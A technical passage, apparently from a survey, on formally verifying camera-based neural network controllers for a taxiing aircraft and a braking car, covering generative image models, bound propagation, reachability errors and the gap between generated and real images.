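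A run covered by this result can still leave the runway. With the timing used above and perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 10 metres out with its nose 10° outwards drifts to about 10.4 metres before returning. The forward computation can follow it because the grid extends to 11 metres. For both guarantees to hold, the aircraft must start in a state that the backward computation has proved safe.

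Ordinary simulation gives consistent results. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer ran the same network 400 times in the X-Plane flight simulator, with slightly different steering gains and starting positions up to 5 metres from the centre line. After 20 seconds the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centre line on average and 1.02 metres at most. The runs used X-Plane's own images under four cloud conditions, so they also give some evidence of how the network handles images that the generator did not produce.

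### Comparing generated and recorded images

The team measured separately how well the generator imitates the camera. For a training image o, they looked for the nearest image the generator can produce:

d(o) = min ‖g(s, z) − o‖,

where the minimum runs over the generator's permitted inputs and the bars stand for a distance between images. *Recall* at a threshold r is the share of training images with d(o) ≤ r. If recall reached 100% at r = 0, every training image would have an exact generated match.

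The course project estimated recall from random samples of generated images, but a sample can miss the best match. Finding the best match is an optimisation over a network with four inputs, like finding the largest steering angle, so branch and bound can compute d(o) to within a chosen tolerance.

Katz and colleagues compared two distilled generators in this way. One no longer drew the dashes of the centre line, an example of *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. The fault is easy to overlook in single pictures because the real camera sometimes captures a gap between two dashes, so a picture without a dash can be realistic. A discriminator that judges one picture at a time may therefore accept every picture from a generator that never draws a dash.

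Recall reveals the fault because it starts from the real images. Suppose a dash brightens four of the 128 pixels by 0.5 each. If distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, a generated image that lacks only the dash is √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 away from the recorded one. Every training image with such a dash has a d(o) of about 1, so recall stays low until the threshold reaches that value.

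A generator with this fault could make the safety proof easier. It produces less varied images for each state, so the range of steering angles tends to be narrower, each cell has fewer successors, and more cells are proved safe. Someone who chose between the two generators by the number of cells proved safe might therefore pick the one that had lost the dashes. The proof's results are weak evidence of safety until the generator's recall has been checked.

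The measure depends on the choice of distance, as Strong and colleagues point out. A distance of 1 can mean one pixel that is black instead of white, or a barely visible change of 0.09 in all 128 pixels, and the controller may react differently to the two. The position of the match also matters, because if an image recorded at two metres resembles only an image generated for three metres, the proof does not cover what the controller does with it at two metres. High recall on the training images is evidence only about that clean stretch of runway in the conditions the team photographed.

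### What the guarantee covers

If the surrogate system starts anywhere in a cell proved safe, it stays within 10 metres of the centre line at every time step, for any sequence of latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. In this system, the aircraft moves at a constant 5 metres per second and follows the two equations for position and heading exactly, without wind or slipping tyres. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the images their generator models.

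The proof allows the latent values to jump arbitrarily from one second to the next, while a real aircraft passes the dashes of the centre line in a regular order. The proof therefore includes runs in which the view changes in ways no taxiing aircraft would see, and the controller has to keep the aircraft on the runway in those too.

It also leaves out changes that look very small. When Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer let their search program change every pixel by up to 0.028, it found a sequence of images that took the aircraft from near the centre line to more than 10 metres away in 26 steps. At 0.04 it needed only 11 steps, and at 0.027 it found no failure. Changing each of the 128 pixels by 0.028 moves an image by a distance of only 0.32, less than a third of the distance caused by the missing dash in the example above. Recorded images can therefore lie close to generated ones and still lead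 the aircraft off the runway if the differences point in an unfavourable direction every second. A verification tool chose the worst disturbance it could find for each image, so the result does not mean that ordinary differences of this size are dangerous.

Random disturbances are a milder test, but the controller has trouble with strong ones. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verification by sampling, adds random noise to every pixel of the reduced image and uses the same control rule. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line with a heading error of 10° and taxis for 100 metres. The method needs 381 sampled runs to estimate probabilities to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. The controller was required to come within 1 metre of the centre line with a probability of at least 90%, and it failed. This failure does not contradict the proof, because the requirement is stricter than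 staying on the runway, but it shows that convergence towards the centre line depends on fairly clean images.

The proof could in principle cover pixel noise. Strong and colleagues describe how to pad the set of generated images with all permitted disturbances before it enters the controller. But the disturbances bring back 128 independent inputs. Cutting the four original inputs into smaller pieces shrinks the set of generated images but not the padding around it. The optimiser then has to solve a second, high-dimensional problem for the controller inside every step of the first. Strong and colleagues expect the computing time to grow steeply with the amount of noise and the size of the controller.

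## Keeping the computed bounds tight when images are larger

The runway controller receives only 128 pixels. A generator can produce a much larger image from the same few latent variables, so a verifier still has few inputs to cover. But it has to compute bounds on every pixel and then carry them through every step of the control loop. The bounds can loosen at each stage until they are too wide to prove anything.

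### How ranges widen

Suppose a generator draws an image from one state variable, and each pixel changes by at most 0.01 up or down within a cell. As the state increases, half the pixels get brighter and the other half get darker by the same amount. A neuron in the controller multiplies each pixel by 0.1 and adds the results. The changes cancel, so the neuron's value is constant throughout the cell. A verifier that keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel has to allow for all the pixels brightening or darkening together. It therefore computes that the neuron's value could vary by ±0.128 for 128 pixels and ±9.2 for 9,216 pixels.

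Describing each pixel by a linear function of the state, as the runway proof did, removes most of this excess. But a real generator's output is nonlinear in the state, so the linear functions have errors, which the verifier treats as independent across pixels. If each pixel has an error of a tenth of its range, the neuron's computed range is still ±0.92 for the larger image.

Plain interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares these bounds with the true ranges in networks trained to keep the two close. The match worsened quickly as networks grew to seven layers, and more gradually as the layers got wider.

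The control loop loosens the bounds further, and this looseness builds up from step to step. Suppose the toy controller that steers halfway back to zero, with the action −0.5s, is steering a vehicle, where s is the distance in metres to the right of a centre line. If s starts between 1 and 2, its true range after one step is 0.5 to 1. Adding the range of the action, −1 to −0.5, to the range of s instead gives 0 to 1.5, as if a vehicle at 1 metre could move as far as one at 2 metres. The next step starts from this wider range.

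| Step | True range of s (m) | Computed range of s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. If any position more than a metre left of the line is unsafe, the proof fails at the third step, even though no run ever crosses the line.

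Large errors can accumulate even without images. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports this for a controller with only ten neurons when a verifier treats the network and the dynamics separately. Such a verifier assumes that the network could output its extreme values from any state in the current set.

With images, the generator and controller networks usually cause more of the excess than the dynamics do. Geng and colleagues measured this on four simulated tasks by replacing the computed range of actions with one found by dense sampling, which left only the excess from the dynamics. Depending on the task, the networks caused 36% to 62% of the excess when the starting sets covered 1% of the full width in each dimension, and 83% to 96% when they covered 10%.

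### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues divide the excess in the runway proof into two parts. One part, *one-step error*, is the difference between the computed set and the exact reachable set after a single control period. It occurs because the original method computes the range of steering angles separately from the range of states and then encloses the result in a rectangle. The exact set for a small cell may be a thin curved triangle that fills only part of that rectangle.

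*Multi-step error* comes from rounding each rectangle outwards to whole grid cells before the next period starts.

The remedy for one-step error is *composition*, which treats the generator, the controller and the dynamics as a single function from the current state to the next. In the example above, composition simplifies s − 0.5s to 0.5s before computing any range, which gives the exact answer.

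The simplest approach is to add the dynamics to the network as a final layer and run a bound-propagation program on the combined network. This failed for the aircraft because the next heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, which is unbounded near 90°. α,β-CROWN's first rough range for the angle was so wide that the range of the tangent was infinite.

Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a program that analyses a ReLU network exactly. It splits the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear and records how the output depends on the input in each piece. They then replaced the sine and tangent in the dynamics with straight-line approximations and added a proven limit on the error. The method works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

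The remedy for multi-step error is *unrolling*. The verifier joins several copies of the whole loop end to end and computes the state after, for example, two periods directly from the starting cell, so it rounds outwards to the grid once instead of twice. It must also compute the sets for the steps in between, because a vehicle could be unsafe after one period and safe again after two.

Unrolling adds inputs as well as layers. If the state has n variables and the generator draws k new latent values at each step, a network that spans T steps has n + kT inputs. The two-step runway network has 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 inputs. A three-step network for the braking system described below, with two state variables and four latent variables, has 14. Unrolling a full braking run of 238 steps would require 954 inputs, far too many to divide into cells. Unrolling over more steps therefore reduces the advantage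 of a small latent space.

### Results on the runway and the road

On the runway, both remedies helped. The table compares the original method with composition alone and with composition over two unrolled steps.

| Method | Cells reached from one example cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | not given |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 51 |
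| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 |

The original method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. Composition alone removes most of the difference, and unrolling a second step multiplies the computing time by 77.

Some proofs succeed only with the extra precision. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller that returns to the centre line more slowly, the original method failed and both new methods succeeded.

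The second system is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of its distance from the vehicle (up to 60 metres) and its speed (up to 30 metres per second). The controller reads a 32 × 32 image and sets the brakes 20 times a second. One-step composition could not prove any of the 10,000 grid cells safe, even those where the car was barely moving and far from the vehicle.

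In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed, the car moves at between 0 and 0.3 metres per second. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, it loses 0.127 metres per second in each step even without braking, so it stops within three steps, after less than 3 centimetres. It moves at most 1.5 centimetres in the first step, but that is enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. Its speed is now at most 0.17 metres per second, but the cell includes speeds up to 0.3, so the computation starts the next step from 0.3 again. The computed set therefore advances one cell at a time all the way to the obstacle.

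Unrolling three steps raised the number of proved cells to 2,669. Controlling the car less often helped more, because the car moves further between updates and the analysis rounds to the grid less often.

| Image and control rate | Proved with 1 step | Proved with 2 steps | Proved with 3 steps | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 per second | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 38.7% |
| Grey, 10 per second | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 7.4% |
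| Grey, 5 per second | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3.5% |
| Colour, 10 per second | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 7.8% |

The slower controllers performed slightly worse. Simulation found 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 updates per second than at 20, and 4.4% more at 5. The higher number of proved cells is therefore due to an easier proof rather than safer driving.

Cai and colleagues summarise the braking study by saying that the original method proves nothing safe on a system with 24 times as many image outputs, but this combines two experiments. The factor of 24 comes from the colour version, which has 3,072 outputs against the runway's 128, and where one-step composition proved 390 cells safe. The zero comes from the grey version at 20 updates per second, which has 1,024 outputs, eight times as many as the runway. The team inferred that the original method would fail there because it is less precise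 than one-step composition. The control rate mattered far more than the number of image outputs, since the grey and colour results are almost the same at 10 updates per second. The three-step analysis took 3,609 machine-hours in colour, against 374 in grey.

The same effect appears on the runway. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found that the provable share of the grid fell from 90% at one update per second to 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. They avoided the problem by treating the controller as acting continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear function plus a margin for its error, then analysed the result with a program for continuous motion. With this method, the provable share was 84%.

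That figure is valid only if the margins are wide enough, and the verifiers available to the team could not confirm this for about 80% of the cells. In a few others, they found errors about 5% larger than the margin. Widening all margins by a tenth lowered the figure only to 83%, but most cells remained unchecked. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the contest's runway problem set grew out of these checks.

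### Avoiding the grid between steps

Unrolling contributed almost nothing when Akinwande and colleagues later settled every cell of the grey braking system at the full 20 updates per second. Their forward analysis, which carries a box of possible states from one step to the next without rounding it to the grid, proved 2,208 cells safe. Tighter bounds and smaller starting cells added 551, and unrolling then proved only 3 of the remaining 3,777 safe cells.

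A backward analysis proved all the others. It starts from the collision and computes an overapproximation of the states from which a collision is still possible in the time left. The forward analysis then only has to run until its box lies entirely outside that set, which avoids the later steps, where the box would have grown too large.

Akinwande and colleagues do not know why unrolling helped so little. One likely reason is that unrolling helped Cai and colleagues mainly by reducing rounding to the grid, and the newer method doesn't round between steps. The complete result took 1,043 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, nearly all on cells the earlier study had left undecided.

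Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to keep the relations between time steps with less computation. They apply branch and bound to the whole loop instead of one pass through the network, and refine the bounds on the dynamics together with those on the controller's neurons. They report significant improvements over earlier verifiers for nonlinear systems with neural network controllers.

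The type of network also limits what can be verified. *Attention* layers, the main component of transformers, multiply computed values together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The colour system of Cai and colleagues, with attention in both its generator and its controller, did not fit in the memory of an H100 at 20 updates per second. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator and then compared three networks for estimating distance. In ten hours of processor time, they proved 120 cells with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with the larger attention network from the original system. The larger network was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 for the other two.

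### A generator without latent variables

Geng and colleagues reduce the excess at its source, because their generator has no latent variables for the verifier to bound. They train it on pairs of states and camera images to reduce

L = average of wᵢ(ôᵢ − oᵢ)² + λ(C(ô) − C(o))².

Here o is the camera image, ô is the generated one, i runs over the pixels, and C is the controller.

The weights wᵢ make errors count more in the parts of the image that affect the controller. To find those parts, the team covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how much the action changes. Each pixel's score is the average change over all patches that include it. Pixels with low scores get low weights, so the generator receives little penalty for drawing the background badly.

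The second term, the *control-consistency loss*, penalises differences between the controller's actions on the two images. It matters because an image can look right and still produce the wrong action. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill, adding this term cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The difference between runs with generated images and runs with real images fell from 3% of the state range to 0.07%, while the image error rose slightly.

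The factor λ balances the two terms, and Geng and colleagues set it to 0.1. Above 1, the actions hardly improve while the images get much worse, and the generator then reproduces the controller's responses more than the camera's images. Even at 0.1, the training depends on a particular controller, so engineers who change the controller have to check the generator again.

On MountainCar, two other standard tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum) and a braking car, the team compared this generator with a conditional GAN that has two latent variables. For each starting set, the verifier computed an interval for the *robustness*, the margin (negative for a failure) by which a run meets its requirement. The deterministic generator made these intervals between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. For the braking car, which must stop within 3.5 metres of the obstacle without touching it,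 the average width fell from 1.83 metres to 0.48.

The deterministic generator was also more accurate than the GAN, with errors in the action 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller, so the narrower intervals did not come from a worse imitation of the camera.

But the comparison changes both the training method and the latent variables. The study does not include a GAN with its latent values fixed at one point, which would have separated the two effects. It also gives the verifier the GAN's whole latent range without splitting it. Some of the extra width in the GAN's bounds is therefore real variation between its images, and some is looseness that splitting could remove, but the results do not show how much is due to each.

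### Comparing four ways to compute bounds

Because the generator works with any verifier, Geng and colleagues could compare four programs on the same loop. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. CROWN works backwards from a neuron, layer by layer, to express its limits as linear functions of the network's inputs. This gives tight bounds but takes a separate backward pass for every neuron whose range the method needs, including thousands in the image layers.

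The team's default, a mode of a library called auto_LiRPA, carries linear functions of the inputs forwards through the network and works backwards only from the final output. The forward part takes little computation because it tracks only two inputs. StarV describes the possible values by sets with linear constraints and solves optimisation problems to find their limits.

| Method | Robustness interval, pole on a cart | Seconds per starting set | Robustness interval, braking car (m) | Seconds per starting set |
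|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.695 | 0.07 | 1.960 | 0.13 |
| auto_LiRPA | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.624 | 1.85 |
| CROWN | 0.010 | 53 | 0.231 | 98 |
| StarV | 0.010 | 894 | 0.205 | 149 |

For the pole, auto_LiRPA's bounds are nearly as tight as those of the slow methods. For the braking car, CROWN's interval is less than half as wide as auto_LiRPA's but takes 53 times as long to compute. The choice of method depends on how many starting sets the verifier has to check. Geng and colleagues had to check thousands, so they chose auto_LiRPA and tightened its results by splitting.

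Splitting can't always make up for a fast method's loose bounds. Within the same time limit, IBP checked nine times as many cells of the four-dimensional pole task as auto_LiRPA but settled none of them. IBP also settled nothing for the pendulum, while auto_LiRPA left 23% undecided.

### Choosing where to split a cell

Cutting a four-dimensional cell in half along every dimension gives 16 smaller cells. Cutting along one dimension at a time takes less computation but requires a way to choose the dimension. Geng and colleagues base the choice on why the cell is undecided.

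The method first simulates 1,000 runs and fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of any starting state. If the prediction changes sign within a cell, the cell probably contains both safe and failing states. The method then splits the cell along the dimension in which the prediction changes most, to separate the two.

If the prediction has the same sign throughout, the bounds are probably too loose. The method tries a cut along each dimension, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' actions over the 20 steps. It then cuts along the dimension with the largest total. Errors in the statistical model can waste time but can't make a verdict wrong, because every verdict comes from the computed bounds.

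The cart example shows why the comparison covers the whole run. The requirement that the pole stay within 12° of upright hardly depends on the cart's speed, and a single image does not show the speed. A rule based only on the requirement or only on the current image therefore rarely or never splits the speed. But the speed changes where the cart is in the following images, which widens the range of later actions. The new rule split the speed in 34% of its cuts.

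In 800 seconds, the new rule reduced the undecided part of the four-dimensional starting set to 8.18%. Cutting every dimension in half left 21.88% undecided, and always cutting the widest dimension, a stronger alternative, left 17.94%. The gain was smaller elsewhere. In a four-dimensional version of the braking task, with uncertain brakes and road friction, the new rule left 56% undecided, against 61% for the best alternative. In the two-dimensional tasks, it was about as good as the best simpler rules.

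### Whether to keep latent variables

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables hurt verification. GANs use these variables to produce varied images, but verification is easier when the set of images is small. Because the variables have no physical meaning, nobody can say which range corresponds to real conditions. Engineers therefore choose a wide range, and the verifier has to cover images that the camera would never produce.

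The argument for keeping latent variables is that a real camera can record different images in the same state. Katz and colleagues need them to represent the passing runway markings, and Cai and colleagues need them to represent the weather and the appearance of the car ahead. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic generator is easier to verify only because it has no variation to bound.

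How much this matters depends on what changes in each test.

| Study | What can change the image in a fixed state | What the proof lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, runway | Distance down the runway | Two latent variables, from −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | Lighting, weather and other scenery | Four latent variables, from −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Geng and colleagues, four tasks | Nothing | Nothing |
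| Akinwande and colleagues, colour braking | Height of the sun | Height of the sun, from 0° to 90° |

Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, so in their tests a latent variable has nothing real to represent, and any variation it adds is an error. The results are good evidence for leaving latent variables out of such systems, but the tests did not cover changes in lighting. The team acknowledges that its generator may perform poorly with large lighting changes or cluttered backgrounds.

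The complaint about wide ranges does not fit the braking study by Cai and colleagues well, because their proof covers only latent values within 0.01 of zero. They describe the generator's latent variables as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If they trained the generator with that distribution, only about four in a billion random draws have all four values in the proved range. The verified system is therefore close to deterministic, and the same is true of the complete result that Akinwande and colleagues obtained with this generator. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges will require faster methods. The objection that nobody can say what a range means does apply, because a proof for values up to 0.01 does not correspond to any statement about weather or light.

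A deterministic generator has a different problem when appearance varies. Suppose a runway dash is in view in half the images recorded in a given state, and a certain pixel has brightness 1 with the dash and 0.4 without it. The single value with the smallest average squared error is 0.7, a grey that the camera never records there. The control-consistency loss has the same weakness. If the controller steers 2° left on one image and 2° right on the other, the single action with the smallest average squared error is to go straight ahead, and a proof about that action does not cover either of the real ones.

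In such a system, a deterministic generator can support a claim about one standard appearance for each state, such as a clean road at noon. To extend the claim to other conditions, engineers would need to bound how much those conditions can change the controller's action and add that bound to the computed range at every step. Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real system for later work.

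The generator that takes the sun's height as an input is a compromise. Its output is also fully determined by its inputs, so it avoids unexplained random variables, as Geng and colleagues recommend, but it still includes a condition that changes the image. Its developers report that it reproduces unseen colour images better than the GAN of Cai and colleagues, with an average pixel error of 0.118 compared with the GAN's 0.191. The comparison favours the new generator because it received the true height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their range.

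Proofs with this generator are less complete than those with the GAN. After 550 hours of processor time, Akinwande and colleagues had proved 47% of the colour braking cells safe and found failures in 35%. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed. The proofs also cover only the conditions that someone chose to include, which here means the sun but not rain or a different car ahead.

As in the runway proof, the latent variable can change freely at every step, so the proof has to cover a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. Since the real sun hardly moves while a car brakes, engineers could divide its range into nine bands of 10° and do a separate proof for each. Every run with a fixed sun would fall within one band. This would require nine times as many proofs, regardless of the number of steps in the run, but each would cover much less variation.

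## Images the generator cannot produce

A proof about the surrogate system applies to the real one only as far as the generator can reproduce what the camera records. The *coverage gap* is the difference between the images the real environment can show and those the generator can produce. Part of it comes from training errors, which more data or a larger network can reduce. Better training does not remove the rest, which comes from the small number of latent variables, the continuity of the network, and the absence of rare events from the training images.

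### Too few dimensions

When the state is fixed, the images from a generator with two latent variables form a surface in the space of all images. A ReLU network divides the latent square into finitely many pieces and is linear on each, so the surface consists of flat pieces with at most two dimensions. If position and heading also vary, the set of images the runway generator can produce has at most four dimensions, while the pixel space has 128.

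Real images can vary in many more ways than a generator with two latent variables can reproduce. Sensor noise alone has 128 dimensions because it changes each pixel independently. Even without noise, if the images in one state vary in five independent ways, such as sun, cloud, wet patches, tyre marks and the position of the dashes, the generator can match almost none of those images exactly.

A generator with too few latent variables to produce every image can still come close to all of them by folding. Suppose the images in one state depend only on cloud and wetness, each from 0 to 1, and form a flat square with sides of length 1. A generator with a single latent variable produces a curve in that square. The points within a distance ε of a curve of length ℓ have an area of at most 2εℓ + πε². To come within 0.01 of every image, the curve must therefore be at least about 50 long and wind back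 and forth across the square. If the latent variable runs from 0 to 1, the generator's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 50, or about 500 for a distance of 0.001. A steeper generator needs smaller cells, so leaving out a latent variable can make the proof harder.

### Scenes with nothing in between

A box of latent values is *connected*, meaning that a path inside the box joins any two of its points. A continuous generator turns that path into a gradual change from one image to another, so the set of images it can produce is also connected.

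Real scenes often fall into separate kinds. For example, the brake lights of the car ahead are either on or off. Suppose a pixel on one of the lamps has brightness 0.9 when the light is on and 0.2 when it is off. If the generator can draw both cases, then somewhere on the path between them it draws an image in which that pixel has brightness 0.55. A generator that never draws such half-lit lamps must therefore leave out one of the two real cases.

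Images of half-lit brake lamps are extra, so at worst they make the proof fail on a scene that never occurs. Leaving out images of lit lamps is much more serious, because the proof then does not cover cases where the car ahead brakes. GAN training can encourage this omission, since the discriminator penalises half-lit lamps.

The generator can also make the transition very steep. If ten lamp pixels change from 0.2 to 0.9, the two images are √(10 × 0.7²) ≈ 2.2 apart. With a Lipschitz constant of 50, the transition spans a latent distance of at least 2.2/50 = 0.044, or about 3% of a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Few random samples would show a half-lit lamp, but a verifier has to cover every latent value in the range, including those that produce one.

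*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) describes AdaGAN, one remedy for mode collapse in GANs. AdaGAN fits a sequence of generators and reweights the training examples each time to recover what earlier generators missed. Together, the generators can produce several separate sets of images. For a verifier, this adds one discrete input that selects the generator, so two generators only double the number of cases. But somebody has to know that a second kind of scene exists and have images of it to train on.

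### Events missing from the training data

If a condition appears in one of every 10,000 images, a training set of 10,000 independent images has a 37% chance of not containing it. If there are 1,000 such conditions, which together make up a tenth of all images, the training set will lack about 368 of them. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a study of rare failures in vehicle perception, describes driving as a few very common events and a large number of rare ones. Successive frames from one drive are far from independent, so a real training set of this size would lack even more of the rare conditions.

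Researchers disagree about how well diffusion models handle rare cases. The survey *Beyond the Norm* (2025) calls them promising for rare events because they train stably and produce varied samples without mode collapse. More specific studies are less favourable. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) reports that diffusion models and the related flow models can fit most of the data well but misrepresent the frequency or size of extreme events. In *Beyond Linear Diffusions*, Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model adapted to extreme conditions was significantly more accurate under those conditions than a standard one, using two synthetic datasets and one financial dataset. None of these studies put a generator in a control loop, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras.

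A generator may produce a rare scene too seldom or be unable to produce it at all, and only the second fault matters for a proof. *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025) reviews SeedSelect, which greatly improved a diffusion model's images of rare categories by choosing the starting noise carefully, without further training. The model could evidently produce these categories already, but random noise seldom led to them. A verifier would include such images because it covers every latent value in the permitted range, however unlikely. This is another reason to be cautious about the narrowed latent ranges in the runway and braking proofs, because the removed values may be the ones that produce unusual scenes.

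### Assuming a largest distance

One way to deal with the gap is to assume a limit on its size and extend the proof to cover everything within that limit. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that for every state s and every environment e, some latent value z satisfies

‖P(s, e) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Every camera image lies within a distance ε of an image that the generator can produce *for the same state*. If ε = 0, the two images match exactly, and a proof about the surrogate would also hold for the real system.

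Let Rₜ be the set of states the real system can reach from a start s₀ after t steps. Let Qₜ be the corresponding set when the controller may receive any image within ε of a generated one:

Qₜ₊₁ = all states f(s, C(o)) with s in Qₜ and ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z.

The containment theorem states that Rₜ lies inside Qₜ at every step. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sets contain only s₀. Suppose Rₜ lies inside Qₜ, and take any state in Rₜ₊₁. The real system reached it from some s in Rₜ after the camera recorded an image o = P(s, e). This s is also in Qₜ. By the assumption, o lies within ε of g(s, z) for some z, so the definition of Qₜ₊₁ allows o, and the new state is in Qₜ₊₁. If every Qₜ avoids the unsafe region, so does the real system.

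### Sampling the starting states

To save computation, Ma and colleagues run this analysis from a random sample of starting states instead of covering them all with cells. They call the method *semi-probabilistic* because the result is statistical for the starting states but still covers the worst case for the latent variables. If the verifier proves V of N independently drawn starts safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the share of all starts that are safe is at least

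V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the proved share of the sample differs from the true share by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²), and setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

If all of 1,000 sampled starts pass and δ is 0.05, the square root is 0.043, so at least 95.7% of starts are safe, with 95% confidence. The formula is cautious when every start passes. A direct calculation gives a bound of 99.7%, because if the true share were lower, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be under 5%. With either bound, the unproved starts could all lie in one corner of the state space, and a vehicle that often starts there could fail often.

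### Four experiments and a test of the assumption

Ma and colleagues applied the method to four systems, each with ten latent variables between −1 and 1.

| System | Images for training the generator | Pixels | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft, X-Plane 11 | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | At most 12.5 m from the centre line |
| Car in the CARLA driving simulator | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | At most 1 m from the lane centre |
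| 1:10-scale car in a model city | 400, after the CARLA training | 8 × 16 | At most 1 m from the lane centre |
| Drone in the AirSim simulator | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | Altitude of 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch up to 1.2 radians |

The drone's task is to fly past an obstacle, but the requirements listed for its proof concern only altitude and tilt.

The team also took controllers that already performed well and trained them further to make them easier to verify. This training penalised wide bounds on each controller's reachable states, concentrated on starts that were hard to verify, and gradually increased the number of steps. The team then sampled 2,000 starts per system and, with δ = 0.05, computed the guaranteed share of safe starts for increasing numbers of steps. With that sample size, the formula can give at most 97.0%. The team reports significantly higher guarantees than for three earlier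 safe-training methods, and shows the values as curves.

For the runway task, Ma and colleagues also tried a diffusion model. Diffusion models normally start from noise with as many numbers as the image has pixels, so they added a network that expands a short latent vector into that noise. The GAN gave better driving and stronger guarantees than the diffusion model.

To test the assumption about ε, the researchers searched for the latent values that best reproduced each camera image in a separate test set. They searched by gradient descent, which can miss the best match and so tends to overestimate the gap between a camera image and the closest image the generator can produce. They repeated the test with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 latent variables. In all four systems, the average squared error per pixel fell rapidly as the number of latent variables increased.

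This is good evidence that ten latent variables can describe typical images, but ε has to hold for the worst image, which is hard to judge from an average. The published paper gives no value for ε, and its account of the experiments does not mention padding the generated images. The reported guarantees therefore appear to cover the generator's images but not the camera's.

### One shadow and the cost of including it

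Suppose a shadow that the generator cannot draw changes 20 of the runway controller's 128 pixels by 0.3 each, and the generator matches the rest of the image perfectly. If the shadowless image is the generator's best match, the distance between the two images is √(20 × 0.3²) = 1.34, so ε must be at least 1.34. If the shadow appears in one of every 1,000 test images, it raises the average squared error per pixel by only 0.000014, which is too little to see in a plot of averages.

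Padding with ε = 1.34 includes the shadow, but it also includes every other change of the same size, such as a change of 0.118 in all 128 pixels at once. The search program of Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer steered the same controller off the runway with changes of 0.028 per pixel, a distance of 0.32. If the undisturbed images lie within about 1 of a generated one, the padded set contains those failing images too, and no sound verifier could prove this controller safe.

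Even clean images may require a large ε. Akinwande and colleagues compared the distilled runway generator's output with unseen images and found a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in their data, as it does in the controller's input, this error corresponds to a distance of 0.46. They did not search for the latent values that best match each image, which would reduce the distance.

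Like pixel noise, padding brings back one input for every pixel. The runway network then goes from four inputs to 132, and the drone's images add 4,096 inputs.

The Euclidean ball is a poor description of a shadow because it allows every pixel to change in its most harmful direction. Suppose the steering angle changes by 1° per unit of brightness in each pixel, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. The shadow can then change the angle by at most 20 × 0.3 = 6°, while the worst image in the ball changes it by 1.34 × √128 ≈ 15°.

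Describing the shadow by its position, width and darkness would add three inputs instead of 128. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) take a similar approach in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They describe uncertain observations using geometric changes to the image and build a map from states to images that a verifier can bound. Describing effects this way keeps the proof small, but it works only for effects engineers have thought of.

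### Measuring the gap after the controller

A difference between two images matters only if it changes what the controller does. The action is often a single number, so differences in it are much easier to measure than differences across thousands of pixels. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) take this approach without a generator in *Bridging Dimensions*. They train small networks to imitate the image-based controller while reading the state directly. They then verify the small networks and widen the result by a statistical bound on how far the two systems differ.

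They define the difference in two ways. The *trajectory discrepancy* is the largest distance between the two systems' states at any time in a pair of runs from the same start. The *action discrepancy* is the largest difference between their actions. To bound either discrepancy, they run both systems from 60 random starts in each region of the state space and sort the 60 results. For 95% confidence, they take the 58th smallest result as the bound.

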